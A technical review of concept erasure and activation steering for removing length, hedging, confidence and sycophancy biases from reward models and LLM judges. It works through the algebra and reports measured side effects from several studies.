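He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, work out what happens when an engineer erases a cue that is associated with the task. They studied privacy in image embeddings, the vectors an image model computes for a picture. The algebra holds for any vectors, so it should also apply to evaluators, but this is an inference, and the measured damage may differ.

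Let h be an activation, and let z be 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones. Let κ be the share of good answers. Then the covariance that erasure deletes is

Cov(h, z) = (1 − κ)c₀ + κc₁ + κ(1 − κ)(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here c₁ is the covariance between activation and length among good answers, and c₀ is the same covariance among bad answers. The shares of long answers among the good and the bad are ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, and the mean activations of the two groups are μ₁ and μ₀. The terms with c₀ and c₁ make up the within-quality part, which shows how activations change with length when quality is fixed. The last term is the association part, which points from bad answers to good ones and exists only because good answers are long more often (or less often) than bad ones. LEACE and the other global methods erase the sum of the two parts.

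Suppose an engineer has 100 long answers, 75 of them good, and 100 short answers, 25 of them good. The model's activation for each answer has two entries. The first is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and the second is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, so the model stores quality and length separately. The average activation is (0.75, 1) for long answers and (0.25, 0) for short ones. The difference between these averages is (0.5, 1), which points partly along the quality axis. Among good answers alone, or bad answers alone, the difference is (0, 1).

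Now take a frozen readout that uses only the first entry. This grader has no length bias at all. Its scores still covary with length, because long answers are better on average, so LEACE changes them. Apart from a constant, the new score is the old one minus half a point for being long:

| Answer | Score before erasure | Score after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Good, short | 1 | 1 |
| Good, long | 1 | 0.5 |
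| Bad, short | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, long | 0 | −0.5 |

Long and short answers now both average 0.25, as linear guardedness requires. Erasure has also given the grader a new bias against long answers. This half-point penalty comes from the data used to fit the eraser, and it remains if the grader later scores answers whose length is unrelated to their quality.

### Why equal averages force unequal treatment

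The example isn't a special case. Take any score that treats equally good answers alike on average, so that good answers average G and bad answers average B whatever their length. Let π₁ be the share of long answers that are good and π₀ the share of short answers that are good. Then

- the average score of long answers is B + π₁(G − B);
- the average score of short answers is B + π₀(G − B);
- the difference between them is β(G − B), where β = π₁ − π₀.

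He and colleagues measure association with β, which is 0.5 in the example. Linear guardedness makes the difference zero for every linear score, so if β isn't zero, G must equal B, and the score no longer separates good answers from bad ones on average. A linear score that still separates them must therefore differ between long and short answers that are equally good. It can shift all the long answers down, as in the example, or separate good from bad more weakly among long answers than among short ones.

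The same conflict leaves information about the cue in the activations. After erasure, the two parts of the covariance formula sum to zero. If good and bad answers still have different mean activations, the association part isn't zero, so the within-quality part must cancel it. Length then remains linearly readable among equally good answers, where an unbiased grader should ignore it.

A better global eraser doesn't avoid this. SPLINCE preserves the covariance with quality, so it must keep some information about the cue among answers of equal quality. Making activations fully independent of length, so that even a nonlinear reader couldn't recover it, would require the same choice. The argument about averages doesn't depend on activations, so it should apply equally to a correction that subtracts a regression line on length from the scores, or to any retraining method that equalises the average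 scores of long and short answers.

LEACE can leave the cue readable even when β is zero. If length shifts the activations of good answers in one direction and those of bad answers in another, LEACE deletes only a weighted average of the two shifts, so part of each remains.

### Estimating the cost in advance

He and colleagues measure accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores above a randomly chosen bad one. Ties count as half, and 0.5 is chance. For a grader, there are four types of pair, depending on whether the good and bad answers are each long or short. Shifting the scores of all long answers by the same amount can't change comparisons between two long answers or two short ones, so any loss of accuracy comes from pairs with one of each.

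Let A be the AUROC among answers of similar length. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each of the four groups, and good and bad answers are equally far apart in both length groups, then after erasure

- AUROC for a good long answer against a bad short one = Φ((1 − β)Φ⁻¹(A))
- AUROC for a good short answer against a bad long one = Φ((1 + β)Φ⁻¹(A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With A = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(A) is 1.28. At β = 0.5, the pairs that follow the association drop to Φ(0.64), or about 0.74, and the reverse pairs rise to Φ(1.92), or about 0.97.

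The gain doesn't make up for the loss, because pairs that follow the association are more common. In the example, they make up 56% of all good–bad pairs, and the reverse pairs only 6%. If the grader started at 0.90 on every type of pair, erasure lowers its overall AUROC to about 0.81. At β = 0.1, the same calculation gives a drop of only about 0.003. The drop grows roughly with the square of the association, so it becomes large only when the association is strong.

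This estimate needs only the unedited model's accuracy at separating good answers from bad ones within each length group, and the number of answers in each of the four groups. It assumes that erasure doesn't change within-group accuracy, though real erasers do change it slightly.

### Erasing within each quality level

If the association part causes the damage, the engineer can leave it in place. Task-conditional LEACE, a method from He and colleagues, deletes c₀ and c₁ and keeps the association part. It runs ordinary LEACE on two concept variables, one recording length among good answers only and the other among bad answers only. The result is a single fixed edit. The engineer needs quality labels to fit the edit but not to use it. In the example with 200 answers, the edit leaves the unbiased grader's scores unchanged.

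By design, the method does not provide global guardedness. After the edit, the activation's covariance with length is (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) times its covariance with quality, which is what would remain if length could be predicted only through quality. A linear probe can therefore still predict length to some extent, and long answers can still score higher on average if they are better on average.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the cue to erase was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β was 0.77. In a grader, pneumothorax would correspond to quality and the tube to length. They split the data by patient, fitted the erasers on one part, trained new readouts on the erased vectors and tested them on other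 patients. The main results, from an image model trained on X-rays, were these AUROCs:

| Measure | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear readout | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, nonlinear readout | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Linear readout, untreated cases against images with neither condition nor tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
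| Linear readout, treated cases against the same images | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Before erasure, treated cases were easier for the linear readout to detect than untreated ones, probably because it used the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE they were much harder to detect, even though the readout had been refitted. Mixed pairs accounted for 0.128 of the 0.176 loss. The advance estimate for them was 0.146, which was too high because an eraser fitted to one set of patients works only partly on others.

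Task-conditional LEACE cut the loss of accuracy by 76%, and among patients with the same diagnosis it left the tube about as hard to detect as LEACE did. So LEACE lost most of that accuracy without hiding the tube any better within a diagnosis. Results were similar in two other image models. But the study tested only one pair of labels from one hospital, and He and colleagues had explored the data before fixing their analysis plan.

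The nonlinear readout, a small neural network, lost only 0.021 after LEACE, so most of the information about the disease remained in a form that a linear readout couldn't use. An LLM judge edited at a middle layer might lose little for the same reason. But its later layers would be frozen, whereas He and colleagues trained their network on the erased vectors.

A second test covered many weaker associations. It used four image models and photographs of celebrities' faces labeled with attributes such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". The test included 85 pairs of attributes, with β between 0 and 0.684 in size. The advance estimate of the mixed-pair loss was off by about 0.003 on average and accounted for 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs, compared with 41% to 53% for a prediction from the size of β alone.

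One of the hypotheses that He and colleagues fixed beforehand was that task-conditional LEACE would reduce the mixed-pair loss across all 85 pairs. This hypothesis failed. The average loss fell for all four models, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for twelve tests. Most of the pairs were only weakly associated, so there was little loss to recover. In the most strongly associated third, the method removed about two thirds of the loss. In the least associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can delete two directions where LEACE deletes one.

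For a grader, the main difficulty is probably getting enough labelled data. The engineer needs enough answers for every combination of length and quality, and long bad answers and short good ones are rare when length and quality are strongly associated. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without pneumothorax, which left about 100 for fitting a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. In images without pneumothorax, a linear classifier detected the tube slightly better after task-conditional LEACE than after LEACE (0.651 against 0.608).

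The quality label also has to cover everything that counts as quality. If it records only whether the final answer is correct, completeness still varies among the correct answers, and the edit will erase the part of completeness that correlates with length, as if it were bias. He et al. also used labels with only two values, so an engineer with scores from 1 to 10 would have to group them into two classes or extend the method.

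### Matched pairs and natural data

An engineer can also keep quality out of the bias direction by estimating it from pairs of answers that differ only in length. In the example with 200 answers, the average of the long answers minus the average of the short ones was (0.5, 1). If the engineer instead pads each answer without changing its content and averages the differences between the two versions, the result is (0, 1). Projecting out that direction removes length and leaves the quality entry unchanged.

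Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, explain that natural data can't supply such pairs because a longer answer usually differs in content as well. They create two kinds of artificial pair: answers with the same meaning and different lengths, and answers with about the same length and different content. They use a classifier to check that the same-meaning pairs do preserve meaning. They use both kinds to retrain a reward model, but the same-meaning pairs are also what an engineer needs to estimate a length direction. Because the information in each of these pairs stays fixed, the direction represents padding and leaves out the useful content that longer answers often add.

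An unbalanced dataset can substantially distort a steering direction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) estimated directions for ten concepts from differences in means, using either a natural mix of topics or a set in which about 90% of examples came from one group of topics. With the skewed set, the cosine between the estimated direction and the topic direction reached 0.849, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component from the direction raised the score to 0.583.

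*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) contrasted a model's successes and failures at deciding whether one statement follows from another. The failures were concentrated in one class, so the difference of means mainly captured a preference for one label. Principal component analysis had the same problem. One remedy the paper describes is to balance successes and failures within each class. An engineer who compares a judge's right and wrong verdicts should do the same, because otherwise the direction may only capture a preference for the first answer.

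When a language model pads an answer, it may also change the tone or formatting, and those changes enter the direction. To avoid this problem when measuring how much an attribute affects a reward model's score, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, rewrite twice, so that both versions they compare have been through the rewriter. The same precaution should help in estimating a bias direction, such as Fein and colleagues' length direction, which comes from comparing rewritten answers with originals. Because that direction is based only on correct answers, it may also miss part of the effect of padding on incorrect ones.

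When rewriting is impractical, an engineer can balance natural data by sampling or weighting answers so that good ones are equally common among long and short answers. This makes β zero in the fitting data, which removes the association part from the covariance. Balancing controls only for the kinds of quality that the labels record, whereas a careful rewrite also holds unlabelled kinds fixed.

Neither approach helps if the model represents the cue and quality along the same direction. An engineer could check for this with pairs of answers like Kim and colleagues', which have equal length but different content. The average difference between the better and worse answers gives a quality direction to compare with the direction from padding. If the two still overlap, the overlap probably lies in the model rather than in the data. Fein and colleagues suspect that agreement with the user overlaps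 with quality in this way. No single projection could remove it from their reward models without losing some useful signal.

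## Measured side effects in embeddings and language models

Most measurements of the side effects of erasure come from ordinary language models and from text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare documents. The edits are the same ones an engineer would apply to an evaluator, although these models don't grade answers.

### Erasing parts of speech at every layer

*LEACE* tested erasure in 2023 on a concept that language models depend on heavily, part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on). In a procedure they call concept scrubbing, the researchers erased it from the input to every layer of seven models from two families, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. They then measured how well each model predicted ordinary text.

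They reported the results in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower scores are better. As a control, they projected out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. They also ran the experiment with SAL. The last column gives the score for predicting each token from its overall frequency, ignoring context.

| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
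|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random dimensions did almost nothing, so the number of deleted dimensions can't explain the damage. LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's score by 1.04 bits. Part of that rise is the effect the experiment was meant to measure, not a side effect, because a model that uses part of speech to predict the next word predicts worse without it. SAL raised the score by 2.55 bits. Since both methods hide part of speech from linear predictors, the extra 1.51 bits are best understood as damage to other information. According to the paper,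 an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech.

The rise under LEACE is probably also too high an estimate of reliance. In three of the four Pythia models, predictions after LEACE were worse than predictions from token frequencies alone. Losing the distinction between nouns and verbs shouldn't make a model worse than one that ignores context, so some of the rise probably comes from the frozen layers receiving activations unlike any in training. The random control doesn't rule this out, because deleting a few random dimensions out of thousands usually removes little of the activations' variance and so changes them much less than LEACE does.

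The choice of erasure method can also change which layer seems to rely most on a concept. In a second experiment, the researchers erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had only a mild effect before layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. An engineer who used INLP to choose which layer to edit would probably have picked the wrong one.

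Erasing gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies did much less damage. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again, to 0.158. The refitted classifier may have used gender information that could still be read from the embeddings of people in the same profession.

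### Source and language in document embeddings

Erasure can also make a model more accurate at its main task. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to erase the source or language of documents from the embeddings of ten models. When a collection mixes sources or languages, embeddings tend to group by origin, so senators' tweets about immigration end up closer to other tweets than to bills about immigration.

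One test used summaries of Swiss court rulings in different languages and measured how often a summary's closest match was the summary of the same ruling in the other language. With the model E5-large, this share rose from 0.175 to 0.826 for German and Italian. The gain was smaller for French and Italian, from 0.831 to 0.983, because they were already close in the embedding space. For summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia and the legal database LexisNexis, the share of correct matches with the same model rose from 0.209 to 0.381.

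These conditions favoured erasure. The paired summaries described the same ruling in both languages, so language gave almost no information about which ruling a summary described. This made it a nearly irrelevant cue, in the sense used for graders. The cue could also do a lot of harm to search with the unedited embeddings, because search compares whole vectors and a large difference in language can outweigh similar content. Across the tests, the improvement tended to be larger when a single direction accounted for more of the variance in the original embeddings (a correlation of 0.79).

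Fan and colleagues then tested whether the erasers hurt performance on other tasks. They used two embedding models and two erasers, one fitted to congressional bills and newspaper articles and the other to the Wikipedia and LexisNexis summaries. They applied the erasers, without refitting them, to tasks from MTEB, a standard collection of embedding benchmarks. Across eight retrieval tasks, the largest drop was 0.009 and the largest gain was 0.021, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On eight sentence-similarity tests, most scores stayed the same or rose very slightly.

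The researchers also tried removing the first principal component, the direction along which the embeddings vary most. On the Supreme Court summaries, this sometimes worked about as well as LEACE, but it drastically lowered scores on the MTEB legal retrieval tasks. Those tasks can therefore detect harm, which makes the lack of measured harm from LEACE more convincing. Both edits delete a single direction, so the number of deleted directions is a poor measure of the damage.

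The check can still miss damage if the benchmark texts hardly differ along the erased direction. The eraser then shifts them all by about the same amount and leaves the distances between them nearly unchanged, even if the direction carries something useful on other texts. An engineer who tests a length eraser on answers of similar length could miss damage for the same reason.

Erasure did not improve results for English news articles from dozens of sources, many of which contributed only a few articles. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which erasing information about a text's language gave mixed results for multilingual search. They suggest that erasure may work less well for matching short queries to long documents than for matching documents to each other.

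### Stereotypes and factual gender in Llama models

Erasure is harder when the unwanted information is related to something the model should keep. Holstege and colleagues tested this case by having a language model continue sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score for how strongly people associate it with men, and a factual score for whether the word itself indicates gender, as "waiter" and "waitress" do. The researchers aimed to erase the stereotype information while keeping the factual information.

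The researchers fitted each eraser on 219 professions, applied it to the last layer of a frozen Llama model, and tested it on 101 other professions. They chose the test prompts so that the two scores were uncorrelated. They used a regression to estimate how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of the next word being "he" instead of "she". A multiplier of 1 means the score has no effect.

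| Model | Score | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

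SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, so a test of bias alone would barely distinguish them. But they differed greatly in how much of the model's reliance on factual gender they also removed. On a logarithmic scale, which makes these values easier to compare because they multiply, Llama 3 8B kept about 43% of that reliance after SAL, 69% after LEACE and 88% after SPLINCE.

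SPLINCE made the two Llama 2 models rely more on factual gender than before. The method's constraint could explain this. If professions with high factual scores also tend to have high stereotype scores in the fitting data, part of the activations' covariance with factual gender comes from the stereotype. SPLINCE removes the stereotype but has to keep the total covariance, so it amplifies the remaining factual signal. The same association would explain why every stereotype value ended up below 1, so that stereotypes now push the models slightly the other way. For the same reason, LEACE made the unbiased grader in the earlier example penalize long answers.

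The edit was supposed to preserve the factual value, but editing more layers made the results erratic, with some large changes. On Llama 2 7B, the value was 15.71 before editing. SPLINCE gave 37.94 when applied to the last three layers, 15.09 for the last five and 78.17 for the last nine. LEACE was steadier for three and five layers, at 14.30 and 14.35, but reached 26.12 for nine.

In a second task, WinoBias, the model had to work out which of two people, such as a mechanic and a clerk, a pronoun referred to. When applied to the last layer, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of three Llama models, especially on sentences that went against the stereotype. But Llama 2 7B's accuracy with SPLINCE declined as the researchers edited more layers. They suspect that covariance with 40 professions at once was hard for the method to preserve. SPLINCE's occasional failures in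 middle layers matter for LLM judges, because engineers often edit judges there. Preserving the covariance with a label at one layer doesn't ensure that later layers can still use the information in its new form.

Holstege and colleagues also varied the strength of the association between gender and profession. They trained BERT to tell professors' biographies from others and erased gender from its last layer. In the training data, both the share of men who were professors and the share of women who weren't ranged from 50% to 90%. In the test data, gender and profession were unrelated. After each erasure, they refitted the readout with a penalty on large weights. As the association grew, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. At 90%, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared size of the embeddings' covariance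 with profession, and SAL kept 0.1%.

Erasure reduced accuracy much less on the full set of 28 professions, where gender was probably a weaker clue to the label. With a frozen readout, accuracy was 81.3% before any edit, 78.4% after SAL and 81.1% after either LEACE or SPLINCE. After a refit, the methods were statistically indistinguishable.

### General ability after steering

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, measured how steering affects general ability. They used three models of seven or eight billion parameters and 15 behaviour tasks covering social bias, moral judgment, truthfulness and agreement with the user. For each task, they built steering vectors from the model's own right and wrong answers, then tested the steered models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They repeated everything with 15 random seeds.

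For 12 of the 15 tasks, MMLU scores fell by an average of about 2 points or less across the three models and three ways of building the vector. The average drop was 6 points for a task about moral duties, 13 points for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 21 points for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In the worst case, a vector meant to reduce sycophancy lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 38 points.

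The sycophancy result is the most relevant to evaluators, because they are also known to be biased toward agreeing with the user. But the test's answer key rewards disagreement with the user, whether or not the user is right, so the steered models had not simply become more honest. In one example, the user is a liberal politician who asks how much more needs to be done for equal rights, and the key gives "Nothing at all" as the correct answer. A vector fitted to such data may teach a model to contradict users, which would be as harmful in a grader as agreeing with them.

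Cui and Chen trace the large losses to high steering strengths, up to 32 for sycophancy and 8 for TruthfulQA. Their automatic search had chosen the strength that gave the best accuracy on the target task, without considering MMLU. When they limited the strength to 5, the average loss for the two tasks fell to 9%. They recommend a strength of about 1. Orthogonal projection can only reduce the component along the bias direction to zero, but a steering vector has no such limit, so an engineer who tunes only for the target task can keep increasing the strength long after other abilities have started to suffer.

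In more recent tests, stronger steering also had more side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared several steering methods with asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt. It measured side effects on language quality, task ability, safety and reliability in two models. Any activation steering method that had a stronger effect than the prompt also had more side effects overall. That ranking depends on how the benchmark combines the side effects into one score. Still, an engineer who plans to steer an LLM judge away from long answers should first test how well an instruction to ignore length works.

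The side effects of steering depend on the method as well as the strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered the larger model Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty or compassion. The most robust method kept the model's MMLU score within about 3 points of the unsteered model's at every strength tested, and it preserved the quality of open-ended answers. With another method, the model did well on a conversation benchmark when steered towards compassion, but its score declined when it was steered towards honesty. A result for one direction may therefore not hold for another, even with the same method and model.

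### How easy benchmarks can hide the cost

Earlier work reported that ablating a refusal-related direction had little effect on chat models' general abilities. But in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that scores on hard reasoning tests mostly fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms. The studies used different models as well as different tests, so the contrast doesn't prove that the harder tests alone revealed the damage, though there are good reasons to expect that they would.

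Small errors accumulate over many steps. If an edit lowers the chance of getting a single step right from 99% to 98.5%, accuracy on one-step questions falls by half a point, which is too small to separate from noise on most benchmarks. On a problem that needs 50 correct steps in a row, accuracy falls from 61% to 47%, a relative loss of 22%. A grader needs many correct steps to check a long proof, but only one to tell a fluent answer from an obviously broken one.

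Another reason is that the model strongly favours the right option on easy questions, so an edit can weaken that preference considerably without changing the choice. Accuracy falls only on questions where the options were already close. For an evaluator, those are pairs of answers with only a small difference in quality, which often decide the outcome of best-of-N selection.

Some side effects don't appear on ability tests of any difficulty. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested steered models on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Most scores changed by less than 5 points, although the largest change was 12.3. The paper concludes that steering preserved general ability. But steering also made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training.

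*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers one behaviour at a time in three models, increases the strength within a range that doesn't degrade the text, and measures how quickly every other behaviour changes. The analysis includes the 47 to 52 behaviours per model that responded reliably to their own steering vectors. An engineer could test an evaluator the same way, by removing or steering against length bias and recording how its accuracy and its responses to confidence, authorship and agreement with the user change.

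## Erasing length, confidence and agreement biases from reward models

Fein and colleagues applied erasure to five reward models. Three come from the developer Skywork and share a training method: Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The other two are AllenAI-Llama-8B and an older model built on DeBERTa, a text encoder that predates today's chat models.

For each bias, the researchers wrote pairs of inputs that differed in the cue and took the difference between the mean activations. They then projected this direction out of the last layer's activation, just before the frozen readout. They used full strength (α = 1) for every bias except stated confidence.

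### Length

To build the length test, the researchers had a language model solve each GSM8K problem 100 times, kept one correct and one incorrect solution, and had the same model pad the correct one. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after the researchers erased the length direction.

| Model | Concise correct, before | Concise correct, after | Padded correct, before | Padded correct, after |
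|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

After erasure, DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell by 37 points. The lost accuracy had come from the padding rather than from good judgment, because the model was at chance on concise answers before erasure.

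The four newer models are biased against long answers. Padding a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points, probably because their developers had overcorrected by training them on data chosen to remove a bias toward long answers. Erasure recovered most of this loss in three of the four, and accuracy on concise answers changed by less than a point. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant, which can happen because equal average scores don't guarantee equal win rates.

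This was a favourable test, because the pairs held correctness fixed and the test problems resembled those used to fit the direction. Fein and colleagues also applied the length edit to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of varied prompts. The correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it rose from 0.37 to 0.44, as expected from removing a penalty on length. Judged by this correlation alone, the edit would seem to have made AllenAI-Llama-8B more biased.

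### Hedging

The hedging direction came from comparing answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with the same answers stated directly. Before erasure, hedging a correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by between 9 and 31 points. Afterwards the drop was at most 1.8 points, and two models were slightly more accurate when the correct answer was hedged than when it was stated directly.

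After erasure, the reward models still had useful preferences between hedged and direct versions of an answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B had originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer almost every time, whether it ranked the answers to that question correctly (99.7%) or not (98.6%). After erasure, it preferred the direct version on 65.4% of the questions it got right and 33.7% of those it got wrong. The general penalty on hedging had masked the model's ability to judge when hedging was appropriate. If hedging moved every activation by the same amount, erasure would have left the two versions tied. Hedging probably shifts an activation differently when the model rates the answer highly, and the projection removes only the part of that shift that lies along the average.

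### Stated confidence and the strength of the projection

Erasure did the most measurable damage to stated confidence. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They also recorded whether the model ranked the correct answer first without any labels. A well-calibrated model should favour "high" on questions it gets right and "low" on questions it gets wrong, so they correlated the two results. They then fitted a direction for each confidence level and projected out all of them at three strengths.

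| Model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Erasure at full strength more than doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B, from 0.18 to 0.39, the highest value for any model, but cut it in Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35 and AllenAI-Llama-8B improved. The 95% intervals are all within 0.01 of these values, so sampling noise can't explain the differences.

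A model's preference for "high" over "low" has two parts. The bias is a bonus that every answer gets. The useful signal depends on whether the model judges the answer convincing. If the bias is large enough, the model picks "high" every time and the signal has no effect on its choices.

Two invented models each get half the questions right. In model A, the direction to be erased adds a bonus of 3 for every answer, while other directions add 1 on questions the model gets right and subtract 1 on questions it gets wrong. In model B, only the direction to be erased contributes, adding 3 on questions the model gets right and subtracting 1 on the others. The table gives the advantage of "high" over "low" at each strength.

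| Strength | A, question right | A, question wrong | B, question right | B, question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| α = 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| α = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Model A initially picks "high" for everything, and full erasure reveals its signal. The same erasure leaves Model B, which was perfectly calibrated, with no preference. Erasing at half strength halves both of B's numbers without changing their signs, so B makes the same choices as before. Erasure can do more harm to a well-calibrated model because the direction already carries useful information about which answers to trust. Fein and colleagues similarly reason that in a model without a strong bias, stated confidence should be entangled with the model's own confidence.

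At a strength of 1.5, the projection overshoots and reverses the component along the direction. Model A then picked "low" for every input. In the four newer real models, the correlation fell to 0.06 or less.

The pattern is based on very few models. Of the four newer ones, the two built on Llama lost signal at full strength and the two built on Qwen gained it, so the base model may matter as much as the initial calibration. An engineer would need questions with known answers to choose the strength for each new reward model.

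### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

Fein and colleagues used RewardBench 2 to check whether the edits harmed general accuracy. They report a mean over the five models of 70.1% before editing and 69.3% to 70.1% after it, well within the five-point loss they were prepared to accept. (The per-model figures below give slightly lower means after editing, from 69.2% to 69.8%.)

| Bias erased | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | DeBERTa |
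|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 85.4% | 79.8% | 69.8% | 26.4% |
| Length | 89.5% | 85.4% | 77.9% | 69.0% | 24.2% |
| Position | 89.4% | 85.3% | 79.1% | 69.9% | 24.3% |
| Hedging | 89.3% | 86.0% | 79.6% | 69.9% | 24.2% |
| Stated confidence | 89.4% | 85.5% | 79.2% | 69.9% | 24.1% |
| All combined | 88.9% | 85.4% | 77.9% | 68.1% | 25.6% |

Most questions offer four answers, so DeBERTa was already close to guessing before the erasure and had little accuracy to lose. Among the newer models, AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest drop, at 1.9 points.

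Erasing the confidence directions did not change Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2, which stayed at 89.4%. If that edit ran at full strength, the model lost almost two thirds of the correlation between confidence and correctness. Accuracy probably stayed the same because few answers in the benchmark state a confidence level, so competing answers hardly differ along the erased directions.

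Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the size of the scores. In one Skywork model, erasing the hedging direction cut the average gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2, but no Skywork model's accuracy changed by more than 0.6 points. Much of the narrower gap is due to rescaling, because the spread of the scores shrank too.

### Agreement with the user

In the sycophancy test, the user's message ends with "I think the answer is" and one of the options. The bias direction is the difference between replies that endorse that option and replies that give another. Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model followed a wrong suggestion on questions it otherwise got right, and how often a right suggestion rescued it on questions it otherwise got wrong. These are unweighted averages over their four question sets:

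| Model | Followed wrong suggestion, before | After | Rescued by right suggestion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

In every model, erasure reduced helpful agreement by more than harmful agreement. Some loss of helpful agreement is unavoidable, because the rescue rate covers only questions the model gets wrong on its own, and a model that ignored the user entirely would gain nothing from a correct hint.

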